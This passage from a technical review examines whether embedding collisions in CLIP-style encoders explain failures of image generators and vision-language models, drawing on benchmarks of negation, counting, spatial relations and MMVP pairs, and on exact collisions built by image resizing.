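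### What the pooled embedding leaves out

Even when a generator uses only CLIP, two prompts with colliding pooled embeddings give it partly different inputs. For example, if each word is one token, "a bowl with many apples" and "a bowl with few apples" have identical vectors at the first four positions (the start marker and "a bowl with"), because later words can't affect them. The fifth vector differs because it belongs to "many" in one prompt and "few" in the other. The pooled embedding comes from the end marker and can lose this difference.

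Stable Diffusion's image network could learn to use the vector for "few" directly, though in early versions most of its input is padding that resembles the end marker. Pooled similarity should therefore predict failures better for generators that rely more on the end marker than on individual words.

Generators can also fail without any collision, as the baseline's 20.5% failure rate suggests. A prompt may have a distinct embedding and still describe something the generator can't draw.

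*TIE* (2026) instead uses two token-level measurements from CLIP's text encoder, neither of which requires generating an image. A token's entropy indicates how likely the generator is to leave out the concept, and attention between words in the encoder's first layer indicates how strongly an attribute is tied to its object. Like pooled similarity, both take little compute. They apply to a single prompt, so a tester wouldn't need to find a second prompt that collides with it.

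### Errors in the encoder and in the image network

The form of CLIP's embeddings may be the main reason a generator gives an attribute to the wrong object. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) froze the network that produces Stable Diffusion's images and adjusted only the text embedding. The images improved, so the image network could draw such scenes better when given a better embedding. The paper also found that irrelevant words contribute too much to CLIP's token vectors, but rates this as a minor source of error.

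The adjusted embeddings might contain information that CLIP never supplied, so this experiment alone can't establish that the encoder had preserved which attribute belonged to which object. But in the same paper, a linear map trained to turn CLIP's ordinary output into a better embedding also improved the images. A linear map can't create a distinction that is missing from its input, so at least part of the information must have been in the token-level features, in a form that the image network used poorly.

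Missing objects may have a different cause. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) attributes them to the image network, where cross-attention links each word to regions of the picture. If the regions for two objects overlap too much, one object can disappear. According to the paper, CLIP's text encoder may also contribute significantly because it handles complex sentences poorly.

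Large counts can go wrong even if the encoder represents the number perfectly. In a simple model from Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, an image has room for objects in $M$ distinct regions, and the generator places $n$ objects independently and at random. Two objects in the same region merge into one. When $n$ is small compared with $M$, the expected number of lost objects is about

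$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

With 200 regions, an image of ten objects loses 0.2 objects on average to merging, while an image of fifty loses nearly 6. Fewer objects merge if the generator coordinates their placement. Consistent with this, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the image has the requested number of objects, prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.32 for random layouts and 0.31 for natural scenes. Wadhwa and colleagues don't claim that merging is the only cause of wrong counts, and their model can't account for images with too many objects.

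Adding a stronger text encoder has not removed these errors. *ORCA* (2026) points out that generators which combine T5 with CLIP still attach attributes to the wrong objects, reverse spatial relations and miscount. It argues that the text encoder preserves the sentence's structure in a form suited to language, and that the image network's training doesn't directly reward aligning that form with the picture. If so, prompts with clearly different embeddings can still produce the same wrong image, and a collision search would miss them.

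*Everything in Its Place* (2026) concludes that the text encoder is a key determinant of a generator's spatial ability. On the paper's spatial benchmark, Qwen-Image, which encodes prompts with a large language model, scored 60.6%, the best result for an open generator. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 54.0%. But Qwen-Image has 20 billion parameters and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 8 billion, so the comparison can't separate the encoder's effect from the effects of model size or training data.

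### Negation in current generators

Negation had the highest success rate of MultiMon's categories, and newer generators still handle it badly. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested six generators on pairs of prompts such as a desk with a lamp and "a desk without a lamp". Their automatic score measures how much the estimated presence of the negated content drops between the two images, and a perfect generator would score 1. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open generators averaged 0.027.

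These low scores are partly due to weaknesses in the evaluator. One of its three components is CLIP, whose estimates hardly changed between the two images, and the evaluator's categories for individual pairs agreed poorly with people's. The human results are more informative. Annotators judged 300 prompt pairs on both FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 and still saw the negated content in 87.3% of the images that should have excluded it.

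That is close to what a collision would produce, but not quite the same. The researchers used the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair, so prompts with identical embeddings would give identical images. In about 37 of the 600 human-rated pairs (6.2%), the content appeared when the prompt asked for it and was absent when the prompt excluded it. The opposite happened in 3 pairs (0.5%), so the generators do use the negation a little.

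Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, provide data for another check. They generated 211,200 images with eleven generator configurations, using prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image passes only if it contains the named objects and satisfies the statement about them, so an image without a cup fails both prompts. No image can pass for both, so if a generator treats the two prompts alike, its accuracies on them can't add up to more than 100%.

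| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 118.9% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 115.9% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 110.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 110.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 105.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 102.7% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 101.8% |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8% | 43.9% | 98.7% |
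| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% | 95.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 80.2% |

Sampling error on each sum is about 3 points. If the positive and negated prompts match throughout the benchmark, as they do in its examples, the first five generators can't be treating the two kinds of prompt alike. A sum below 100% is inconclusive, because missing or surplus objects lower both accuracies. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the only generator in the table that encodes text with CLIP alone, has the lowest sum. A collision could explain this, but so could a frequent failure to draw the objects at all. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a negation-aware version of CLIP, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, although they also changed another setting.

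The problem was clearest for colour, where accuracy averaged over all configurations fell from 85.0% when the prompt requested a colour to 31.3% when it forbade one. Generators that ignored the negation would pass at most 15% of the time, so the negation had some effect, but not nearly enough. Across all prompts, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out in 41.5% of failed statements.

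Most of the newer generators in these two studies encode prompts with T5 or a language model, alone or alongside CLIP, so their failures are weak evidence that CLIP collisions are the cause. MultiMon's categories can still help testers find prompts that generators get wrong, even where CLIP collisions don't explain the failure.

### Counting and position

Image generators have become much better at drawing small numbers of objects. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's image generator drew one, two or three objects correctly every time. Its accuracy was 92.5% for four objects, 71.3% for five, between 55% and 65% for six to nine, and 12.5% for ten. Among MultiMon's examples, this generator would therefore rarely get two versus four children wrong, but it would probably fail on the picnic with twelve people.

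*NumBench* extends the range to 100 objects. For requests of up to 25 objects of one kind, SDXL scored 0.553 and FLUX.2-dev 0.560. For 76 to 100 objects, the scores were 0.076 and 0.081. The two models scored about the same even though SDXL uses CLIP-style text encoders and FLUX.2-dev uses a language model, so a better encoder evidently isn't enough to fix counting. The figures for the highest counts are rough because people disagreed about how many objects those images contained.

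Automatic tests can also exaggerate how often current generators fail. GenEval, a widely used test from 2023, covers counting, colours and positions. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, but this is a good reason not to compare an old GenEval score with a newer benchmark's results.

Position remains difficult on newer tests. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) sets spatial tasks that a model has to answer with an image. GPT Image 2 scored 54.5 and people scored 87.8. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 generators on 1,200 layouts, each described in two prompts. One prompt gives positions as the viewer sees them, and the other gives them relative to an object's own left, right, front or back. If a person faces the viewer, an object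 on the person's left should appear on the right of the picture.

GPT-Image-2 got 68.2% of the viewer-centred prompts right but only 38.2% of the object-centred ones, and Seedream 5.0 got 64.1% and 44.3%. To count as right, an image also had to show objects facing the right way. All 22 generators did worse on the object-centred prompts. A collision search isn't designed to find this weakness, because the two prompts describe the same layout and should produce the same picture.

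## Whether colliding images produce wrong answers in vision-language models

The vision-language models of 2023 failed most of MMVP's 150 CLIP-blind pairs, although people found the questions easy. By 2025, most leading models got well over half of the pairs right. The early failures show that searching for colliding images can find questions that are hard for models. It is much less certain that the collisions caused the failures, because several other weaknesses would produce similar scores.

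### The first MMVP scores

Some papers, such as *DreamRealm* (2026), report both item accuracy on MMVP (the share of questions a model answers correctly) and pair accuracy (the share of pairs in which it answers both questions correctly). Random guessing gives 50% item accuracy and 25% pair accuracy, so a model that scores "50% on MMVP" could be performing at chance or fairly well, depending on the measure.

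*Eyes Wide Shut?* reports pair accuracy for models tested in late 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, and Google's Gemini also did better than chance. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. The other open models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, scored below 25%, as did Google's Bard. The standard error on these scores is about 4 points, so GPT-4V was clearly better than guessing and LLaVA-1.5 was not.

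A model can also score 25% without guessing, if it distinguishes a quarter of the pairs and gives the same answer to both images in the rest. Its item accuracy would then be 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, which is a good reason to report both measures.

The original LLaVA scored only 6.0%, so it must have given the same answer to both images in most pairs. LLaVA-1.5 got four times as many pairs right, though its CLIP encoder had the same resolution and number of patch vectors, so the encoder evidently wasn't the reason the original scored so low. LLaVA-1.5 also had a newer language model and about four times as many training examples for following instructions. The original may have been bad at choosing between two options, since it scored 50.1 on POPE, a yes-or-no test of which objects a picture contains, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 85.9.

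To check whether the wording of the questions caused GPT-4V's errors, the researchers swapped the two options and, separately, relabelled them from (a) and (b) to (1) and (2). Pair accuracy was 40.3% after the swap and 37.3% after the relabelling, both within the sampling error of the original 38.7%. They concluded that the errors came from the model's vision rather than its language model.

The control, which swapped the order of the answer options, makes a preference for a position or label unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model ignored it. The unchanged pair score can't rule out a position preference, because a model that always chose option (a) would get no pair right in either order. Stronger evidence against such a preference is that most individual answers stayed the same after the swap. But a language model's expectations could also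 keep answers the same. For example, one question asks whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed, and a language model that expects open wings would answer "open" in either order, whatever the picture showed.

### Scores of later models

In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on all 300 questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers. Their averages weight the nine patterns equally, although they sorted 35 of MMVP's pairs under the presence of specific features and only seven under text. The first two columns of figures below, calculated from their results for each pattern, weight every question or pair equally, as the earlier scores did.

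| Model | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Pair accuracy as published (patterns weighted equally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 92.3% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.7% | 77.3% | 77.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84.7% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.0% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
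| Pixtral Large | 80.7% | 62.0% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.3% | 57.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.7% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Grok 4 | 64.0% | 44.0% | 39.7% |

Every model in the table scored above GPT-4V's 38.7%. The best was still below the human pair accuracy of at least 91.4%, though models from 2026 may have closed that gap. Position was the hardest pattern, with an average of 52.3%, followed by counting (56.1%) and orientation (56.7%). The models did best on the presence of specific features (80.3%) and colour (75.3%).

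The ranking doesn't follow the models' age or general ability. Llama 3.2, from 2024, beat both of the newer Llama 4 models, and Grok 4 came last by a wide margin. One possible reason is that some models were trained on MMVP's questions and answers (contamination). The benchmark has been public since early 2024, and its photographs come from two widely used collections. A high score alone doesn't prove contamination, and differences in how each model processes images could also have affected the ranking.

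Rerunning the image search on unpublished photographs would directly test whether a model had memorised MMVP. A model that had would do clearly worse on new pairs that people found equally easy. Swapping the options again would be a weaker check, because it would expose a model that had memorised the answer letters but not one that had memorised which butterfly has open wings.

Item and pair accuracy together also give some information about the kind of error a model makes. If a model gives the same answer for both images in a two-option pair, exactly one answer is right. A model with item accuracy $a$ would have a pair accuracy of $2a-1$ if all its errors came from treating two images alike, and $a^2$ if its errors were independent. These predictions differ by $(1-a)^2$, which is tiny for a good model. For GPT-4o, the predictions are 70.0% and 72.3%, and its actual pair accuracy is 71.3%.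 Its MMVP score therefore can't show whether it fails to distinguish certain images or just makes occasional mistakes.

For Grok 4, the predictions are 28% and 41%, and the actual score is 44.0%, so an inability to tell the paired images apart can't explain all its errors. Grok 4 got both images wrong in 24 pairs, including 8 of the 15 on orientation. If it chose one of the two options each time, it must have answered differently for the two images, which is impossible when a model can't tell them apart. It may have confused the viewer's left with the animal's own left, or GPT-4 may have counted unclear answers as wrong.

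### CLIP-style encoders on MMVP-VLM

*Eyes Wide Shut?* tested ten encoders on MMVP-VLM, the companion benchmark with 15 pairs for each pattern. The table shows two versions of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which differ mainly in image resolution, and two newer encoders. DFN ViT-H/14, trained on automatically filtered web data, scored highest. The last column gives the average pair accuracy of Basappa and colleagues' eleven models on MMVP.

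| Pattern | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels | SigLIP, 224 pixels | DFN, 224 pixels | Eleven later models (MMVP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 80.3% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 56.1% |
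| Position and relations | 13.3% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 52.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Structure | 20.0% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 46.7% | 69.1% |
| Text | 6.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 67.0% |
| Viewpoint | 13.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 58.0% |
| Average | 19.3% | 20.0% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 64.2% |

OpenAI's encoders did no better than guessing, and some of the newer encoders' lead may reflect the selection of pairs against the original CLIP.

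According to the paper, larger networks and more training data help with only two patterns, colour and state. The table also shows some improvement on viewpoint, where SigLIP and DFN each matched 8 of the 15 pairs, while the CLIP encoder at the same resolution matched 2. But larger encoders don't always score higher. An EVA-02 encoder with five billion parameters scored 33.3%, less than SigLIP and DFN, which have under one billion each. The newer encoders also differ from CLIP in their training data and, for SigLIP, the loss function, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of scale.

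### The correlation across patterns

The main evidence that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to vision-language models is the correlation, across the nine patterns, between CLIP's accuracy on MMVP-VLM and each model's accuracy on MMVP. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.71 for InstructBLIP, 0.79 for Bard, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-4V. The researchers interpret the high values as a sign that models built on CLIP inherit its weaknesses.

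With nine points, the uncertainty is large. A standard 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP. Each of CLIP's nine accuracies also rests on only 15 pairs, so they are uncertain too. The two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, have almost the same average, but the correlation between their pattern scores is only 0.21. On colour, one matched eight pairs and the other matched three. The paper reports its correlations only for "the CLIP model", without saying which version, and the choice could change them considerably.

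A high correlation doesn't require a shared encoder. Different organisations trained the 336-pixel CLIP and DFN on different data, yet the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.79. Some patterns may be harder than others for any system that learns from captioned photographs. This would also explain the high values for Bard and Gemini. Google hadn't disclosed their image encoders, so the correlations can't show that these models inherited anything from CLIP.

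MMVP-VLM also reuses some of MMVP's pairs, so an ambiguous photograph could lower the scores of both CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on the same pattern. The relationship looks weaker for the later models in the table, whose average scores have a correlation of 0.39 with the 224-pixel CLIP's and 0.22 with the 336-pixel version's. Text is CLIP's worst pattern or close to it, yet these models do better on text than on five of the other patterns. Nine data points are too few to establish that the relationship has disappeared, but CLIP's scores would have been a poor guide to which patterns these models do worst on.

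### What a fair test would need

Collisions predict failures only if models fail less often when CLIP places two images farther apart. MMVP can't test this because it contains only pairs that CLIP places very close together. NaturalBench's random pairs are only a rough control, because their images also look less alike.

A better test would sample pairs across a wide range of CLIP similarities while keeping the type of question, the DINOv2 similarity, and how easily people answer as constant as possible. About 100 pairs at high CLIP similarity and 100 at low would usually be enough to detect a difference between failure rates of 60% and 40%. The tester should set the similarity cut-off beforehand and record results for each pair, because averages over patterns can't show whether CLIP and LLaVA fail on the same photographs.

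As with the image generators, the test should also include pairs that collide in only one of two encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, and compare vision-language models built on each encoder. Ideally, the two would use the same language model and training data.

### Information lost in the connector

Image details that the encoder preserves can still be lost in the connector, the network that converts the encoder's patch vectors into inputs for the language model. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied this step. LLaVA's connector keeps all 576 patch vectors, Qwen2.5-VL's merges them in groups of four, leaving 144, and Idefics2's compresses them to 64.

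One experiment compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector. LLaVA kept at most 61.6% of them, and Qwen2.5-VL kept only about a tenth. Two images that are close neighbours in the encoder's output may therefore be much farther apart by the time they reach the language model. A tester with access to the connector could run the collision search on its output instead. The change in neighbours doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost. In a search for photographs of the same bird species, a correct match appeared among Qwen2.5-VL's top five results for 11.7% of queries before the connector and 26.4% after it. LLaVA's rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

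To locate losses within an image, the researchers trained a second network, $f$, to recover the original patch vectors from the connector's output. If $z_j$ is the encoder's vector for patch $j$ and $C(z)$ is the connector's output for the whole image, the loss for that patch is

$$\lVert z_j - f(C(z))_j \rVert^2$$

VizWiz is a set of photographs taken by blind people, with questions and markings of the region that contains each answer. On this set, LLaVA and Idefics2 were more often wrong when the loss in the answer region was high. In one photograph, LLaVA misread a digit whose patches were among the ten with the highest loss.

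This is a useful lead, but not yet a strong predictor. In a related test on COCO captions, the rank correlation between an image's loss and the quality of the model's caption was −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2. Small print and clutter may also be hard to both reconstruct and read, even if the connector preserves them as well as anything else. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate information lost in the connector from failures of their reconstruction network.

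That problem is most serious for Qwen2.5-VL, where the researchers found no clear relationship between loss and errors. Its average loss on COCO was 1.07, compared with 0.09 for LLaVA. The researchers had rescaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation, so if the reported loss is an average over coordinates, a network that always predicted the mean vector would score about 1. The reconstruction may therefore have failed altogether, in which case the result provides little evidence about Qwen's connector.

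### Expectations that override the image

A language model can also answer from what is usual instead of what the picture shows. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 100 medical images with typical anatomy and 100 with rare variants, such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one. Both groups have the same questions but different answers, much as in MMVP. Averaged over 25 models, accuracy was 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on atypical images, at 43.9%, while three medical students averaged 83.0%. When a patient had one fused kidney, the models answered "two" 96% of the time.

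A collision could explain why a model gives the same answer to typical and atypical images, but not why that answer is nearly always the typical one. An expectation learned from typical cases explains both. The two causes can also combine, since an expectation has more influence when the visual evidence is weak.

To look for such weakness in the image embeddings, Mayer and colleagues averaged the patch vectors of two models, Qwen3-VL 8B and the medical model MedMO-8B-Next. They examined the ten questions with the most images. For nine of them, the closest pair of typical and atypical images was nearer together than two typical images usually are.

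This comparison may overstate how similar the images are, because it compares the smallest distance in one group with the median of another. For the question about lungs, the smallest of 256 distances could easily fall below the median even if atypical images were usually farther away. Averaging over all patches also dilutes a local detail such as a sixth finger. Mayer and colleagues consider weak image representations one plausible contributor to the wrong answers, alongside the language model's expectations, but they don't conclude that the encoder is at fault.

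They also tested the influence of expectations by changing the prompt to describe the image as probably atypical, suggest a particular atypical answer, and tell the model to answer differently only if the image provided direct evidence. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images, where the suggestion was correct, and fell from 80% to 42% on typical images, where it was wrong. The text strongly influenced GPT-5's answers, but the image also had some influence, since GPT-5 still rejected a false suggestion in many cases.

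Other changes helped little. Accuracy on atypical images was 25.0% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model (2 billion parameters) and 25.9% for the largest (235 billion). Asking models to draw a box around each structure before counting didn't close the gap between typical and atypical images either. On these questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.7% on typical images and 9.9% on atypical ones.

### Mismatched vision and language representations

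In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trace the failures to a mismatch between the vision model and the language model. They argue that images and text contain different information, so the two models arrange the same concepts differently, and the connector between them can't fully translate one arrangement into the other. They expect this problem to persist however large the models become.

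Part of their evidence comes from pairs of COCO photographs. For each pair, they compared the cosine similarity of the images, measured with the vision-only encoder DINOv3, with that of the captions, measured with a text-only encoder. The two similarities differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of the pairs. In one pair, both photographs showed a small bird on a branch, and the similarity was 0.97 for the captions but −0.06 for the images.

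Pairs like this one are also likely to collide in CLIP because captions leave things out, so the two explanations partly share a cause. But some of the mismatches are encoder errors, as Gideoni and colleagues note. Raw cosine values from different encoders also aren't on the same scale. By the paper's measure, DINOv3's similarities differ about three times as much from those of CLIP's image encoder as from those of the text encoder, even though DINOv3 is also an image encoder. Comparing the order of the similarities instead of their values would avoid this problem.

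A training experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers built a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose image encoder, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, could already recognise zebras, pizzas and umbrellas. The language model had also learned about them. The researchers removed a few of these concepts from the paired images and texts used to train the combined system. The system named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. In one case, it described a zebra as a black and white striped giraffe.

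The encoder could distinguish zebras from giraffes, so a collision search on its embeddings would probably have missed this failure. The experiment shows that a vision-language model can fail because it has not learned to connect two things its parts already represent. It doesn't show that MMVP's questions are hard for this reason, since dogs and butterflies are common in training data.

Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their image encoder. For each model, they measured how often items had the same nearest neighbours in the image encoder as in the language model. Models with more shared neighbours tended to do better on MMVP and on three other tests of common visual failures. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation was close to zero.

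This pattern fits their explanation, but they describe most of their results as circumstantial. Encoders that learned from captions probably agree more with a language model, but they may also be better in other ways. Of the 37 encoders, 26 are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, so they are not 37 independent cases.

The same 37 models could help test the collision account, because one of them is based on OpenAI's CLIP. If collisions matter beyond general alignment, that model should do worse on MMVP than its alignment predicts, but not on the other three tests, whose questions don't come from a search for CLIP's collisions. The prediction is only approximate, because MMVP's pairs collide in CLIP's ViT-L/14 and these models use the smaller ViT-B.

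## Whether the encoder discards the distinction or the downstream system fails to read it

A system may confuse two colliding inputs because the encoder dropped the difference between them, or because the system received the difference and didn't use it. Changing the language model can fix only the second problem, since it can't recover a detail it never received. The encoder may preserve a detail in a form that barely affects cosine similarity, and a better downstream model can then recover it. The best-studied example is the difference between left and right in photographs. CLIP's patch vectors preserve it well enough for LLaVA-1.5 to answer nearly every question correctly, even though the pooled embeddings collide and CLIP itself does no better than chance.

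### How much a near collision leaves to read

Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are $\sqrt{2(1-0.99)} = 0.141$ apart. Suppose one is the typical embedding of a dog facing left and the other of the same dog facing right. Individual photographs scatter around these two points, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along the line between them. A linear reader that puts its threshold halfway between the points errs with probability

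$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the points and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With $d = 0.141$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the reader errs about 0.02% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it errs 24% of the time. The cosine is the same in both cases, so it can't tell a tester by itself whether the distinction is readable.

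Li, Koh and Du (2024) give a small example in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, the first version of their paper on LLaVA and the class token. The vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.989, but their entries are in opposite order. A downstream system that subtracts the first entry from the third gets 2 for the first vector and −2 for the second.

CLIP has much less freedom than such a reader. Given an image embedding $u$ and two captions with embeddings $t$ and $t'$, it picks the first caption if $u\cdot(t-t') > 0$. The text encoder fixes the direction $t-t'$, and the threshold is always zero. Replacing the image with its near-twin $u'$ changes the score by at most

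$$\lVert u-u'\rVert \, \lVert t-t'\rVert$$

If the images have a cosine similarity of 0.995 and the captions 0.98, this limit is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Whenever CLIP scores one caption more than 0.02 above the other for the first image, it must also score that caption higher for the second. A near collision is therefore a serious problem for cosine matching, even if a classifier with a learned direction and threshold would separate the two images easily.

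Only an exact collision proves that the information is gone. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, published in September 2026, derive this from a standard result in statistics. Take a yes-or-no question with opposite answers for two images, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the distributions of the data that reach the language model from each. The best accuracy that any reader of these data can achieve, averaged over the two images, is

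$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \mathrm{TV}(\mu_0,\mu_1)\bigr)$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Preprocessing and encoding normally involve no randomness, so each image always produces the same data. The distance is then 0 if the two sets of data are identical and 1 if they differ in even one bit. The best possible accuracy is accordingly 50% or 100%, with nothing in between.

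The 100% figure has little practical value, because realistic training may never produce the perfect reader. But the result does mean that no similarity cut-off, whether 0.95 or 0.9999, can establish that the encoder discarded the distinction.

If a fraction $\kappa$ of the pairs in a test collide exactly, accuracy on those pairs is 50% and accuracy on the rest is at most 100%, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{\kappa}{2} + (1-\kappa) = 1-\frac{\kappa}{2}$$

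With 10% exact collisions, no model can be expected to exceed 95% accuracy. Pair accuracy on an exact collision is at most 25%, so overall pair accuracy is at most $1-\tfrac{3}{4}\kappa$, or 92.5% in this example.

### Exact collisions made by resizing

Most vision-language models shrink an image before encoding it, which discards information. Cakiroglu and colleagues use this step to build exact collisions with the program AliasForge, which searches for a change to the full-sized image that alters the right answer to a question but leaves the smaller image the same.

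When the common bicubic method halves the width of an image, each new pixel is a weighted sum of eight old ones. In the standard form of the method, the weights are −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, each divided by 256. Now add 1, −3, 3 and −1 to the four old pixels in the middle. The new pixel changes by

$$\frac{29\cdot 1 + 111\cdot(-3) + 111\cdot 3 + 29\cdot(-1)}{256} = 0$$

The neighbouring new pixels weight the same pattern differently, and those weighted sums are also zero. Multiplying the pattern by 20 gives changes of 20, −60, 60 and −20, which are large enough to make a visible stripe in the original but still leave the shrunken image unchanged. AliasForge repeats the pattern over several rows to draw a mark. In one example, one version of a diagram has three marks and the other has two, so the correct counts differ, but the model receives the same data for both.

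Resizing software stores its weights as integers, so AliasForge searches for patterns of integers that cancel exactly. When Cakiroglu and colleagues instead calculated patterns with fractions and rounded them to whole pixel values, all 72 attempts failed, with about 1% of the output values differing.

Suitable patterns of integers exist for every shrinking ratio, but some require changes too large for pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. Shrinking by a factor of 1.5, for example, would require changes of more than five billion. Of the 20 bicubic configurations examined, the 17 that shrink the image by a whole-number factor allow the construction, and the other 3 don't. Lanczos resizing, another common method, would need changes of at least 63,150 even to halve an image.

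The researchers then built pairs for three models and compared hashes of everything each model receives from the image. The hashes matched for all 15 Qwen2.5-VL-7B pairs, all 10 LLaVA-1.5-7B pairs, and all 20 pairs for VisualPRM-8B, a model that scores steps of reasoning. Collisions are hardest to build for VisualPRM because it receives the image as nine tiles plus a thumbnail, and the pair has to collide in all ten. None of the 147 control pairs matched. The researchers also recorded the model's output scores for 18 pairs, and the two images in each pair produced exactly the same score.

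If the encoder discards the distinction between two images, further reasoning can't recover it. Prompting the model to recheck its answer, or taking a majority vote over many sampled answers, leaves accuracy on the pair at 50%. The system has to get new data from the original image, for example by encoding an enlarged crop.

These pairs are constructed, and nobody has found one in a photo collection. Ordinary images seldom have dimensions that allow an exact whole-number reduction, and some newer models process images at their original resolution, which avoids this kind of resizing. Cakiroglu and colleagues had to resize 200 benchmark images first. They obtained 48 exact collisions, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8. They don't estimate how many natural errors have this cause.

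A collision from resizing also has nothing to do with CLIP's training, since resizing happens before the encoder runs. The search behind MMVP would probably miss it. If DINOv2 receives the same shrunken image, it gives both versions the same embedding, and the search rejects the pair as duplicates.

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested whether a system could decide, for natural errors, when to reason more and when to look at the image again. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge 1,280 steps from solutions to visual problems. Telling the model to re-examine the image raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, within sampling error, and giving it an enlarged crop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. But using the correct answer to choose the best of ten crops for each item raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Some errors evidently depend on which part of the image the model receives in detail. None of the methods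 that used only the processed image could identify these errors reliably enough to do better than leaving every answer unchanged.

### The same encoder with different readers

Li and colleagues compared CLIP with vision-language models that use its image encoder without changing its weights. Their main test is What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs of household objects in controlled positions. One pair of photographs differs almost only in whether a dog is to the left or right of a table. Every object appears in every position, so a model can't rely on usual arrangements, such as cups being on tables.

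On the left/right pairs with the most similar embeddings, CLIP's pair accuracy is 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5's is 93.2%. The LLaVA figure comes from the current version of the paper, which scores the model by the probability it assigns to each caption. When LLaVA answers in words, its accuracy is 98.1%. The table uses answers in words and adds two other models built on the frozen encoder, Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V. What'sUp has two sets of objects, A and B, and each row of the table covers about 100 pairs.

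| Difference within the pair | Average cosine similarity in CLIP | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3-V-3.8B | LLaMA-3-V-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, set A | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 80.6% |
| On or under, set A | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% | 20.4% |
| Left or right, set B | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.1% |
| In front or behind, set B | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% | 13.7% | 41.2% |

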